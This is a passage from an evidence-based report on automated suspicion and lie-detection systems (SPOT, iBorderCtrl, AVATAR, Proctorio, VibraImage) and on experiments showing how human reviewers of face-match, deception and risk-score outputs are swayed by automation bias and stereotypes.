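TSA cut the programme's funding after 2013 and shortened its list to 36 signs, which included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. It gave GAO 178 sources in support of them. GAO sorted these as follows:

| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police and industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
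| Literature reviews and other publications without original data | 21 |
| Original research that did not meet accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound original research that did not apply to the sign in question | 12 |
| Sound original research that did apply | 3 |

The three valid sources supported eight signs, seven of which had only one source each. The other 28 signs had no valid evidence. Some of them may still be useful, since perhaps nobody has studied them properly. But TSA had been using behavioural signs for more than a decade, and had four years after the 2013 audit to find the best evidence it could.

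BuzzFeed reported at the time of the audit that TSA had about 2,400 behaviour detection officers and a $186 million programme. In 2019, screeners could still refer passengers for additional screening if they showed signs of stress, fear or deception, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019). HSToday reported that TSA planned to update its procedures that year to reinforce the use of behaviour detection alongside other checkpoint duties, such as checking documents. TSA used seven checklists to supervise the work, but GAO found that none included a check for profiling. TSA thought its training and general supervision were sufficient, but GAO recommended a specific check, and DHS agreed.

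### Machine interviewers at the border

The failure to validate SPOT does not rule out a better method. In 2013 GAO noted more promising results from research on unexpected questions and on automated measurement, neither of which SPOT used. A report by the research organisation RAND found that coding facial expressions frame by frame took people too long to be practical at a checkpoint. Software could do this quickly and combine the results with measurements of the voice and body. A machine can also ask every traveller the same questions in the same way, which makes their reactions easier to compare.

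The European Union funded a test of this approach in iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Before their journey, travellers answered questions from an animated border guard in front of a webcam. Software tracked small movements of their faces as they answered and estimated the risk that they were lying. Border officers could then consider this score alongside document and identity checks.

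O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) tested the lie detector on about 30 volunteers in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. In a role-play about packing a suitcase, some volunteers told the truth and others lied, and the software was right roughly three quarters of the time. With so few people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The liars were also following instructions and had no reason to fear arrest.

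The project later ran pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Trials with volunteer travellers can show whether the equipment works and whether people will tolerate it, but they can measure sensitivity only if the researchers know which travellers lied. In 2019 a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border and answered its questions honestly, but it judged four of her 16 answers to be false. Her case is an example of false positives, but one traveller is not enough to estimate an error rate.

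Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist and member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that oversaw the project for its documents. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* recounts the dispute that followed. In 2021 a lower court partly overturned the agency's refusal but let it withhold some material to protect the developers' commercial interests. Breyer appealed for wider access, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed his appeal on 7 September 2023. Outsiders therefore still could not examine all of the evidence about the publicly funded research.

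Researchers at the University of Arizona developed the American counterpart, AVATAR, a kiosk where an animated face interviews travellers while sensors record their voice, eyes and body. Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, told CNBC in 2018 that it detected deception 60% to 75% of the time, and sometimes up to 80%. This is better than people typically do and close to iBorderCtrl's result, but neither figure measures the hit rate in a real queue.

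### Flags in online exams

Suspicion systems are easier to test in exams, because a university can ask some students to cheat and so know who cheated. Many universities use proctoring software, which watches students through their webcams as they take an exam at home. It flags events such as a student looking away from the screen or moving out of view, or a second person entering the room. A teacher can then review the recording.

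*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Proctorio, a widely used product, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Thirty computer science students took an exam under Proctorio, and the researchers had told six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who independently checked the recordings caught one.

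Bergmans and colleagues put the software's sensitivity at very close to zero. Six cheats are too few to support such a precise estimate, because a system that caught 40% of cheats would still miss all six about 5% of the time. The students were also more skilled with computers than most. But the result is hard to reconcile with a system that catches the majority of cheats. The human check added little. Many of the students believed that the monitoring would deter cheating, and the researchers compared the monitoring to a placebo, which works only as long as people believe in it.

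In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) examined output from exam-proctoring software for about 357 students in four courses at an American university. The software was more likely to flag Black students and students with darker skin for review as possible cheating cases. Women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than lighter-skinned students or darker-skinned men.

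A likely reason is that the software has more trouble detecting dark-skinned faces and treats a missing face as suspicious, so it can flag a student who has done nothing unusual. The study compared flags, not proven cheating, so it cannot give a false positive rate for each group. A teacher who watches the recording can see that the student never left the chair, which makes this error easier to correct than a mistaken reading of fear. Dark-skinned students still come under suspicion more often, and depend on the teacher to look carefully every time.

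### VibraImage and emotion software for police

Some products have reached security forces with much less public testing than SPOT. VibraImage, developed in Russia, measures tiny head movements on video and converts them into scores for emotional and mental states, including aggression and stress. The approach resembles that of the HTX trial in Singapore.

James Wright's *Suspect AI* (2021) reports that police, airport security and nuclear power station operators have used the product, in countries including Russia, China, Japan and South Korea. Organisers have also used it at two Olympic Games and a football World Cup. Wright found no reliable evidence that it is effective, and considered many of the claims about it impossible to prove. Wide use does not show that a product works, as SPOT's use at 176 airports illustrates.

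*Emotional Entanglement* (2021), by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, examined 27 companies selling emotion recognition in China for policing, schools and driver safety. The policing products were meant to pick out suspicious people in public places or help officers question suspects. Companies' descriptions of their products do not show how many of the people flagged were innocent.

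## Experiments on people who check face recognition matches

Reviews of face recognition matches are much easier to study than reviews of alerts about nervous behaviour, because usually nobody finds out whether an officer was right to dismiss such an alert. In a face recognition experiment, the reviewer decides whether two pictures show the same person, and the researchers who chose the pictures know the answer. They can count how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct answers the reviewer rejects.

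Judging whether two photographs show the same person is easy when the reviewer knows the person. With strangers, people commonly get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong even when the photographs are good, and often more than 30% when the pictures vary as much as they do in practice, according to Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). The best software now outperforms all but the most gifted people, so reviewers are often checking software that is better at the task than they are.

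### Choosing from a list of candidates

Investigators who search a database with a picture of an unknown person usually get back a list of similar faces. In a 2015 experiment summarised by Carragher and Hancock, White and colleagues tested how well people use such lists. A commercial system searched a database of millions of images and returned the eight faces most similar to the person being searched for. When the right person was on the list, participants picked that person 45% of the time. When the right person was absent, they correctly rejected the whole list 45% of the time and picked an innocent lookalike the other 55%.

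Passport staff who used face recognition in their daily work made errors on more than half of the trials, as did students. The participants still did better than chance, since choosing at random among the eight faces and "none of these" would be right about 11% of the time. In a similar experiment by other researchers, both novices and professionals made more errors as the list of faces grew longer.

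Experience of checking faces does not reliably make people better at it. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better on average than untrained people. Individual scores vary widely, and in one group of passport officers they ranged from 57% to 95%. German passport officers did better than novices, but those with more years in the job tended to score lower, which may mean that their initial training helped them and their experience did not.

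Professional facial examiners do much better than the passport staff, making errors on candidate lists about 30% of the time, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), which cites White's experiment and a later one. Training may not be the only reason, since examiners may have had more natural ability to begin with, and research on training has found small and inconsistent benefits. Few people who use the software are specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 American government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training in it.

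### How a label changes the answer

An officer who receives an alert already knows the machine's result. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how that knowledge affects a person's own judgement. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who had failed to match pictures of celebrities. The rest looked at 12 pairs of faces on paper and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that it showed the same person to "absolutely certain" that it showed different people.

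One group saw only the pictures. The other volunteers also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers told them came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite label, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

The labels still influenced people. When a pair showed two different people, volunteers wrongly accepted it as a match 17% of the time if the label read "different" and 25% of the time if it read "same". They also accepted more of the true matches when the label read "same", 72% instead of 66%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the gains on one kind of pair offset the losses on the other.

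Earlier researchers had suggested that labels draw people's attention away from the faces. If so, labelled volunteers should have been worse at telling matches from mismatches. Psychologists measure this ability as follows:

d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses scores 0. The volunteers scored 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different" labels and 1.24 with "same" labels. These differences were within the margin of error, so the labels had no clear effect on how well the volunteers told faces apart. The labels did change their threshold, meaning how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same. They required less with a "same" label and more with a "different" label.

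More volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%), yet labels attributed to a person and labels attributed to a computer had almost identical effects. Reviewers who say they distrust the source of a flag may follow it as readily as those who trust it.

A police alert always carries the label "same". The method used for the imagined street camera can estimate how much this label weakens review. Volunteers who saw no label accepted 70% of true matches and 19% of false ones, so their acceptance would multiply the odds that a match is correct by 0.70 ÷ 0.19, or about 3.7. With the "same" label, the figure is 0.72 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.9. The discerning reviewer in the street example multiplied the odds by nine. The researchers chose difficult pairs for these volunteers, but the faces that real software wrongly matches also tend to look alike.

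### Better than alone but worse than the machine

Howard's labels were right only half the time, whereas good software is nearly always right. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their labels on a real algorithm. It had made no mistakes on their 168 pairs of faces, so they added some errors to the labels, mostly on the pairs that were hardest for it to classify. In five online experiments, 608 people in Britain each judged 84 pairs without help and then another 84. For the second set, most of them saw the labels beside the pairs, while control groups continued without help. In half of the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person.

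The table gives the average accuracy of the people who received help.

| The machine's answers | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate, but people not told how accurate | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
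| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Poor | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor, but people not told how poor | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

A good machine made people more accurate, but on average they never did as well as the machine alone. With the very accurate machine, the average person got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong and the machine got two wrong, so at least 12 of the person's errors must have come from overriding a correct answer. The researchers had told these participants exactly how accurate the machine was.

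The participants also failed to catch the machine's mistakes. When the very accurate machine was wrong about a pair, they judged that pair less accurately than people who had no help. Their accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower on pairs that showed the same person and 15 points lower on pairs that showed different people. These figures are rough because they rest on only four pairs, but the larger drop came with the more dangerous error, in which the machine matched two different people.

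In the last experiment, one version of the machine made mistakes only on pairs that 89% to 99% of people had judged correctly without help. People who used this version scored 82.9%, while the machine alone scored 90.5%. Carragher and Hancock had predicted that people would correct the obvious errors, accept the machine's other answers and so outperform it. A wrong answer from the machine lowered people's accuracy even on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones.

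However, people did not follow the machine blindly. The poor machine, which was barely more accurate than chance, did not make them measurably less accurate, even when they had no warning of how poor it was. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people noticed its mistakes on pairs they could judge for themselves, and then relied on it less. This gave them a rough sense of how reliable the machine was overall, but it did not help them identify which of a good machine's answers were wrong.

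Faces that are difficult for people tend to be difficult for software too. For pairs showing the same person, the algorithm's similarity scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.56. The pairs that the software gets wrong, where a reviewer is most useful, are therefore likely to be harder than average for the reviewer. The overlap is only partial, though. Other researchers averaged the separate judgements of people and algorithms and got better results than either achieved alone. In that procedure, the person never sees the algorithm's answer, so it cannot influence them, and a formula sets the weight of each judgement.

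Reviewers' main job is to protect innocent people from wrong matches, and letting some offenders go could be worth it. Comparing reviewers with the machine on overall accuracy may therefore seem unfair. But reviewers can protect innocent people only by rejecting wrong matches, and a wrong "same" from the machine made participants less likely to reject them, even though participants leaned towards answering "different" overall.

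The participants were also members of the public who were paid £2.50, and they may have taken less care than an officer would. Carragher and Hancock acknowledge this but point out that many professionals have only average ability at matching faces.

### Trusting the machine

A 2024 follow-up examined whether trust explains who makes good use of a face recognition system. The 160 participants, all in the United States, matched 40 pairs of faces without help and 40 with a system that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with help, again lower than the system's own. The 130 participants who had said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them improved more than the other 30.

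When the machine was wrong, accuracy fell more among people who trusted it. Each participant saw it make two mistakes. People who trusted it had judged an average of 1.55 out of two comparable pairs correctly without its advice, but judged only 1.06 correctly when its advice was wrong. Among people who did not trust it, the average fell from 1.57 to 1.33. With two pairs per person, this evidence is preliminary, but the pattern makes sense. A reviewer who accepts every answer benefits from the correct ones but catches none of the errors that review is meant to catch.

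Fifteen of the 160 participants corrected both of the machine's mistakes and accepted all its other answers. They were good at matching faces on their own, but so were many who did less well with the machine. Three other participants made no errors on their own, but each made between one and three with the machine's help. An employer could probably find better reviewers by testing candidates, but would have to test them both with and without the machine.

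### Bad advice on hard faces

In those experiments, people saw the machine's answer before giving their own. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, asked people for an answer first, then showed them the machine's suggestion and let them change their answer, so they could see when someone abandoned a correct one. The 320 participants, from five European countries, each judged 30 pairs, of which 24 showed the same person. Half of the participants received pairs that an earlier group had found especially uncertain.

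The table shows average accuracy before and after people saw the suggestions.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71%, then 80% | 58%, then 65% |
| 50% | 69%, then 66% | 55%, then 56% |
| 5% | 64%, then 61% | 54%, then 38% |

On hard pairs, the worst machine lowered people's accuracy by more than the best one raised it. Accuracy fell from 54% to 38%, which is about five more wrong answers out of 30 for the average participant. On ordinary pairs, people mostly ignored the same machine and rated it less useful than the accurate one, whereas people with hard pairs rated the good and bad machines much more alike.

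Nobody would knowingly buy a system that is wrong 95% of the time, but a system that is accurate overall can still fail repeatedly on one kind of picture, such as blurred footage. A reviewer is likely to find blurred footage difficult too. Each group had only 20 people, so the small differences in the table could easily be chance, but the drop on hard pairs is much larger.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also tried a machine whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and then to 5%. On ordinary pairs, participants who were not warned of the changes finished 4 percentage points less accurate than their own first answers. Those who were told each time the machine changed, but not whether the new one was better or worse, lost only 1 point. This small difference fits the idea that people keep relying on a system because it was accurate earlier.

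### Confidence scores and criminal records

Real systems often display more than a match, such as a score for how closely the faces resemble each other or details about the person in the stored photograph. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effects of both kinds of information on 149 American adults who acted as facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants saw a surveillance picture of a real suspect and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. The researchers had found the candidates through an image search, and all three were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

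In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated candidates with higher scores as more similar, with averages of 4.21 for the score of 98, 3.58 for 90 and 3.20 for 84 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the scores had no effect on whom participants identified. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third chose each candidate. All three scores were high, which may have made each candidate seem plausible.

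The other task replaced the scores with short biographies, again assigned at random. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes before, another had been in prison when the crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with similar convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. About 22 participants therefore chose a man who, according to his biography, could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the prison sentence but missed its date.

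A history of similar crimes can be a legitimate reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that two faces match. If it influences the comparison and the investigator then treats it as a separate reason for suspicion, the investigator is counting it twice. The face match will look like independent information even though it came partly from the criminal record.

The experiment can't establish that biographies are more persuasive than scores. All the faces in the biography task were Black and all those in the score task were white, while 69% of the participants were white. People are generally worse at matching faces of another race, and the resulting uncertainty may have increased the biographies' influence. Most participants also failed a test of what they had read, which suggests they weren't paying close attention.

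In the score task 74% of participants identified an innocent man, and in the biography task 57% did. These participants were untrained and might have expected the right answer to be among the three candidates. Specialists tend to be more cautious, but a study of fingerprint examiners suggests that expertise does not fully prevent errors. When researchers shuffled the results of a computer search, the examiners were more likely to declare a match with whichever print was at the top of the list.

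### Why people miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs were mismatches, whereas very few travellers at a border carry someone else's passport. People are worse at spotting rare things. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals. A likely reason is that people who have just seen a long run of genuine matches expect another, and so accept a weaker resemblance.

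Mueller and colleagues built a more realistic test in which only 16 of 160 pairs were mismatches and the faces reflected the ethnic mix of London. They recruited Londoners to judge each pair once without help and once with the output of a real algorithm. The first two of their three experiments had 54 and 56 participants. The algorithm was right about every pair. Its advice helped people with the mismatches, but nobody matched its perfect score.

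People were equally accurate whether the system showed them a similarity score or only the answer "same" or "different". But with only the answer, they were more inclined to declare a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score near the threshold at least shows that the machine's decision was close.

Because this algorithm made no mistakes, the experiment shows how a machine can help people catch impostors but doesn't test whether people can catch the machine's errors. If nearly every match an officer checks is correct, the officer will tend to miss the rare wrong one, just as people miss rare impostors. Better software makes fewer errors, but probably also makes each remaining error harder for the reviewer to notice.

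Automatic passport gates can create the opposite habit. According to Carragher and Hancock, the European border agency requires the gates to reject fewer than 5% of genuine travellers and accept fewer than 0.1% of mismatches. Suppose 100,000 people, ten of them impostors, use gates that only just meet this standard. The gates would refer the ten impostors and about 5,000 genuine travellers to an officer, or 500 genuine travellers for each impostor. Howard and colleagues warn that staff in this position may get used to explaining away the machine's rejections and overriding them. An impostor could then get through even though the machine had rejected him.

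### When there is no second picture

Everyone in these experiments could check the machine's answer by comparing the two pictures, and people who had no help usually got about three quarters of the pairs right. A reviewer who receives a flag for deception or hostile intent has no second picture to compare with the suspect. At the usual 54% accuracy, judging by demeanour multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by only about 1.2, compared with 3.7 for Howard's volunteers who saw no labels.

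The machine may also influence people more when they judge hidden intentions than when they compare faces. Wrong labels misled people most on faces they found hard to judge, and hidden intentions are harder to judge than faces. This is an extrapolation, however, and people might be more sceptical of an accusation than of a face match. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues cite research in which people resisted machine advice on moral questions, including legal and medical ones.

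Officers would find it harder, however, to direct that scepticism at the inaccurate machines. Carragher and Hancock's participants could see that the poor machine was poor because it made mistakes on faces they could judge for themselves. An officer who searches a nervous passenger and finds nothing does not know whether the machine was wrong or the passenger had hidden something well.

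## Experiments on people who receive accusations and risk scores from software

An officer who follows a wrong deception flag treats an honest person as a liar, whereas one who follows a wrong face match mistakes who someone is. Most people are reluctant to treat an honest person as a liar. If they remain reluctant when software advises them to do so, reviewers might protect innocent people better from false accusations than from false matches.

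### Willingness to accuse

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to an accusation from software. They asked 986 people to describe plans for the coming weekend, once truthfully and once falsely, and offered a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the lie. After discarding unusable answers, they used the remaining 1,536 statements to train and test a lie detector. The detector analysed written text, so the experiment does not show whether software can read faces.

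On its own, the detector classified 66.9% of the statements correctly. It flagged 81% of the lies, but also 47% of the true statements.

The researchers then recruited 2,040 Americans to judge one statement each. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author money. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer. One group had no software. A second group saw the detector's verdict automatically, and a third could buy it for £0.05. A fourth group received the same offer, but anyone who accepted it learned that the verdict was unavailable and got the money back. This last group let the researchers check whether people who want a lie detector are more inclined to accuse others even without seeing its verdict.

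The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people. Each group judged 255 lies and 255 true statements.

| | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Verdict for sale | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Verdict offered but unavailable | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Detector alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

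Without software, judges accused only 19% of the writers of lying, although they knew that half were. Showing every judge the software's verdict raised this to 30%, with more than twice as many liars accused and only three more honest people. Judges were still reluctant to accuse, following 87% of the "truth" verdicts but only 40% of the "lie" verdicts.

The detector alone would have accused 120 honest people. The judges who saw its verdicts accused 61, but they also let go more than half of the liars it had flagged. About 61% of the judges' accusations were correct, compared with 63% of the detector's flags. Human review therefore made accusations rarer but no more reliable, much as dismissing flags at random did in the street example.

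People who asked for the verdict behaved differently. About 31% of the third group bought it, and when it was "lie", 85% of the buyers made the accusation. Buying the verdict might have committed people to using it, or the buyers might already have trusted software. A calculation by von Schenk and colleagues favours the second explanation. If about 30% of the judges who saw the verdict automatically were people who would have bought it, and they made accusations as often as the real buyers did while the rest ignored the verdict, the accusation rate would be almost exactly the one observed in that group.

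People who asked for the verdict were not clearly more inclined to accuse without it. In the fourth group, those who asked for it but didn't get it accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who never asked, and the difference could be due to chance. A police officer who volunteers to try a lie detector may therefore be no harsher than his colleagues until he sees its verdict.

The judges knew little about how good the detector was. The instructions for every group with software said that it performed better than people on average. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a later study of how people use lie-detection software, points out that the judges did not learn its accuracy rate. Each judge also saw only one statement. The lies were about weekend plans, and the accused risked losing only a small bonus.

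Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested flags on video instead of text. The videos showed contestants on a television game show who had a reason to mislead each other. Participants relied more on flags they saw before watching a video than on flags they saw afterwards. An officer at a checkpoint normally receives the alert before looking at the person, which is the order that led participants to rely more on the flags.

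### Confident accusations

People might accept accusations more readily if they knew that the software was accurate and its confidence in the verdict was high. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) varied both accuracy and confidence in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Their 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident, whose writers might have lied to get more money from an insurer. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with numbers near zero for doubtful cases. The researchers knew which accounts were true and made the verdicts correct either 54% or 89% of the time.

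Participants gave their own answers on the same scale. On average, they moved the "lie" verdicts 19 points towards "truth", but the "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". They stayed closer to the accurate system's verdicts, but still moved its accusations by 17 points. They departed further from accusations made with more confidence.

The paper's title calls this rejection, which is somewhat too strong, because a participant who answers −20 after a verdict of −45 still thinks the account is a lie. Someone who ignored the system and generally believed people would also be much further from −45 than from −5, so part of the pattern could arise without anyone reacting against the machine's confidence. When the researchers put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks, the combined effect of accuracy, confidence and type of verdict was no longer significant.

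Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account would receive a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie, which is 50% for someone who guesses. Participants' adjustments to the accurate system's verdicts lowered this figure from 90% to 76%. After they adjusted the poor system's verdicts, it went from 54% to 57%, a difference that could be chance.

Overconfidence seems to be part of the reason. Participants who thought they were better at detecting lies than the system departed further from its verdicts. On average, even the group with the 89% system rated themselves slightly better than the system.

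An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, had a similar result with a real detector. The software alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

These experiments are evidence against reviewers blindly obeying lie detectors, but they don't show that reviewers correct the detectors' errors. Loconte's fictitious detector was also far more accurate than the best entry in the 2026 video contest, so the accuracy lost by overruling it is a poor guide to how overruling a face-based detector would affect accuracy.

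### How an expectation of guilt changes an interview

In all these experiments, the evidence stayed fixed while people decided. But officers usually talk to a flagged person, and what they say can affect how that person behaves.

In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) divided 104 psychology students into 52 pairs of one suspect and one interrogator. Half of the suspects took $100 in a mock theft and half did something innocent. Independently of what the suspects had done, the researchers led half of the interrogators to expect that most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent. The expectation, like a random software flag, therefore carried no information about the suspect.

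Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. They were also more likely to conclude that the suspect was guilty. Interrogations were most intense when an interrogator who expected guilt questioned an innocent suspect. Innocent suspects gave more plausible denials, but these interrogators apparently took the denials as resistance and increased the pressure.

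Another 78 students, who did not know what the interrogators had expected, then listened to recordings. They judged suspects to be more defensive, and somewhat more likely to be guilty, when the interrogator had expected guilt. The listeners did not allow for how the questioning affected the suspects.

An alert for deception could set off the same process. The officer expects a liar, so he asks accusing questions and doubts the answers. The traveller becomes tense and defensive, and the officer concludes that the software was right, although he helped cause the behaviour it predicted. A second officer watching the interview might not notice this, since the neutral listeners didn't.

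None of these interrogators received a flag from software, and there were only 13 pairs in each of the four combinations of expectation and guilt. But other researchers have found similar effects. *I think you did it!*, by Portnoy, Hope and colleagues, describes experiments by Hill and colleagues in which suspects accused of cheating answered either neutral questions or questions that presumed guilt. Listeners rated the suspects who were asked questions that presumed guilt as more nervous, defensive and guilty. Among those suspects, they rated the innocent as guiltier than the guilty. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a 2025 review by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, cites further support from a study of interviews by police officers.

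Portnoy and colleagues tested whether suspicion also makes innocent people give worse alibis. They secretly filmed 90 people at a British university doing office tasks in a room where a wallet had been left, then told them that the wallet had been stolen. An interviewer implied to each participant that she thought they were guilty, thought they were innocent, or had no opinion. The participants noticed her attitude, but neither the number of correct details in their alibis nor the share of details that were correct differed clearly between the groups.

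The study used a brief interview with a scripted accuser and was too small to detect a modest effect. In the earlier experiments, suspicion changed how suspects came across to listeners, but here it had no clear effect on facts that the researchers could check against the film. Checking a traveller's itinerary is a safer way for an officer to respond to a flag than watching how the traveller reacts to the question.

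Officers often start with a strong expectation of guilt even without software. Portnoy and colleagues cite an older British study of 1,067 police interviews, which found that interviewers were certain of the suspect's guilt beforehand in 73% of cases. In some of those cases they will have had good evidence, but a deception flag could make officers just as certain with much less evidence.

### When the suspect hears the verdict

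A machine's result can also affect the person under suspicion. In 1973 Peter Reilly, who was 18, found his mother beaten and dying. After hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a polygraph test, which they said was infallible. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said, and he eventually gave a detailed false confession to her murder. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues describe his case and that of Christopher Tapp, who falsely confessed to a murder after a series of polygraph tests, each followed by false feedback about the result, and spent 20 years in prison.

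Such cases do not show how often this happens, but experiments confirm that false evidence can produce false confessions. In one, researchers accused innocent students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. When someone falsely claimed to have seen them press it, the share who signed a confession rose from 48% to 94%, and some came to believe they had done it.

The false evidence there came from a supposed witness. Software might be less persuasive than a witness, or more persuasive if the suspect thinks it is scientific. American police may lawfully lie to suspects about evidence, unlike police in much of the world. But an officer could cite a mistaken flag without lying, because the software did flag the suspect.

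### Errors of omission and commission

Concern about deference to machines began in aviation, where pilots can check an automated warning against their instruments. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

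Students with the aid made errors of omission, in which they missed a problem because the computer had not alerted them to it. They also made errors of commission, in which they followed a wrong recommendation even though reliable instruments contradicted it. In suspicion screening, a guard may likewise overlook a man openly carrying a knife because the software gave no alert, or search a woman because it flagged her, even though her behaviour has an obvious innocent explanation.

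In another comparison, *Automation* reports that the aid helped when it made no error. People with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of those events, compared with 83.68% among people without one. Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. A cockpit monitor that is nearly always right is a favourable case. When offenders are rare, most alerts from a screening system are wrong, so a habit of following the aid that occasionally misleads a pilot would harm innocent travellers at nearly every alert.

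Experts make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots flights that included opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

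The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that had not been there. If officers do the same, an officer who stopped a traveller because of a flag might sincerely but wrongly report that the traveller had looked nervous. The report would seem to support the flag independently, and only a recording could show that it was mistaken.

### Risk scores and stereotypes

People may not defer to every flag equally. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied this with the risk scores that some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Members of the public read descriptions of defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again. Some also saw a computer's estimate.

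Participants who saw the computer's estimate were still less accurate than the computer, and they were poor at judging either its accuracy or their own. The scores also raised participants' estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. A court that checked only the scores for bias would miss the bias that arises when people use them.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that separated deference to machines from deference to stereotypes. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias in that sense.

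In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern called selective adherence. They did this with the human expert's predictions as well as the algorithm's, so the cause was the stereotype rather than any special deference to computers.

The third experiment tested civil servants and did not find selective adherence, so the paper's evidence for it is mixed. The experiment was run shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for checking childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons.

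Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's result on automation bias conflicts less with the aviation experiments than it seems to. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a computer's advice with an expert's. Someone who follows a computer and an expert equally shows no automation bias in the second comparison, but can still make every error that the first detects. In Howard and colleagues' face-matching study, for example, labels from a person and from a computer influenced volunteers about equally.

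Selective adherence can easily occur with emotion and deception flags. A reviewer who already thinks that people of a certain group are aggressive may accept an anger flag on a member of that group and dismiss the same flag on someone else. If the software also scores that group as angrier, as Face++ did with Black basketball players, the reviewer will tend to approve its errors.

### After people see the software fail

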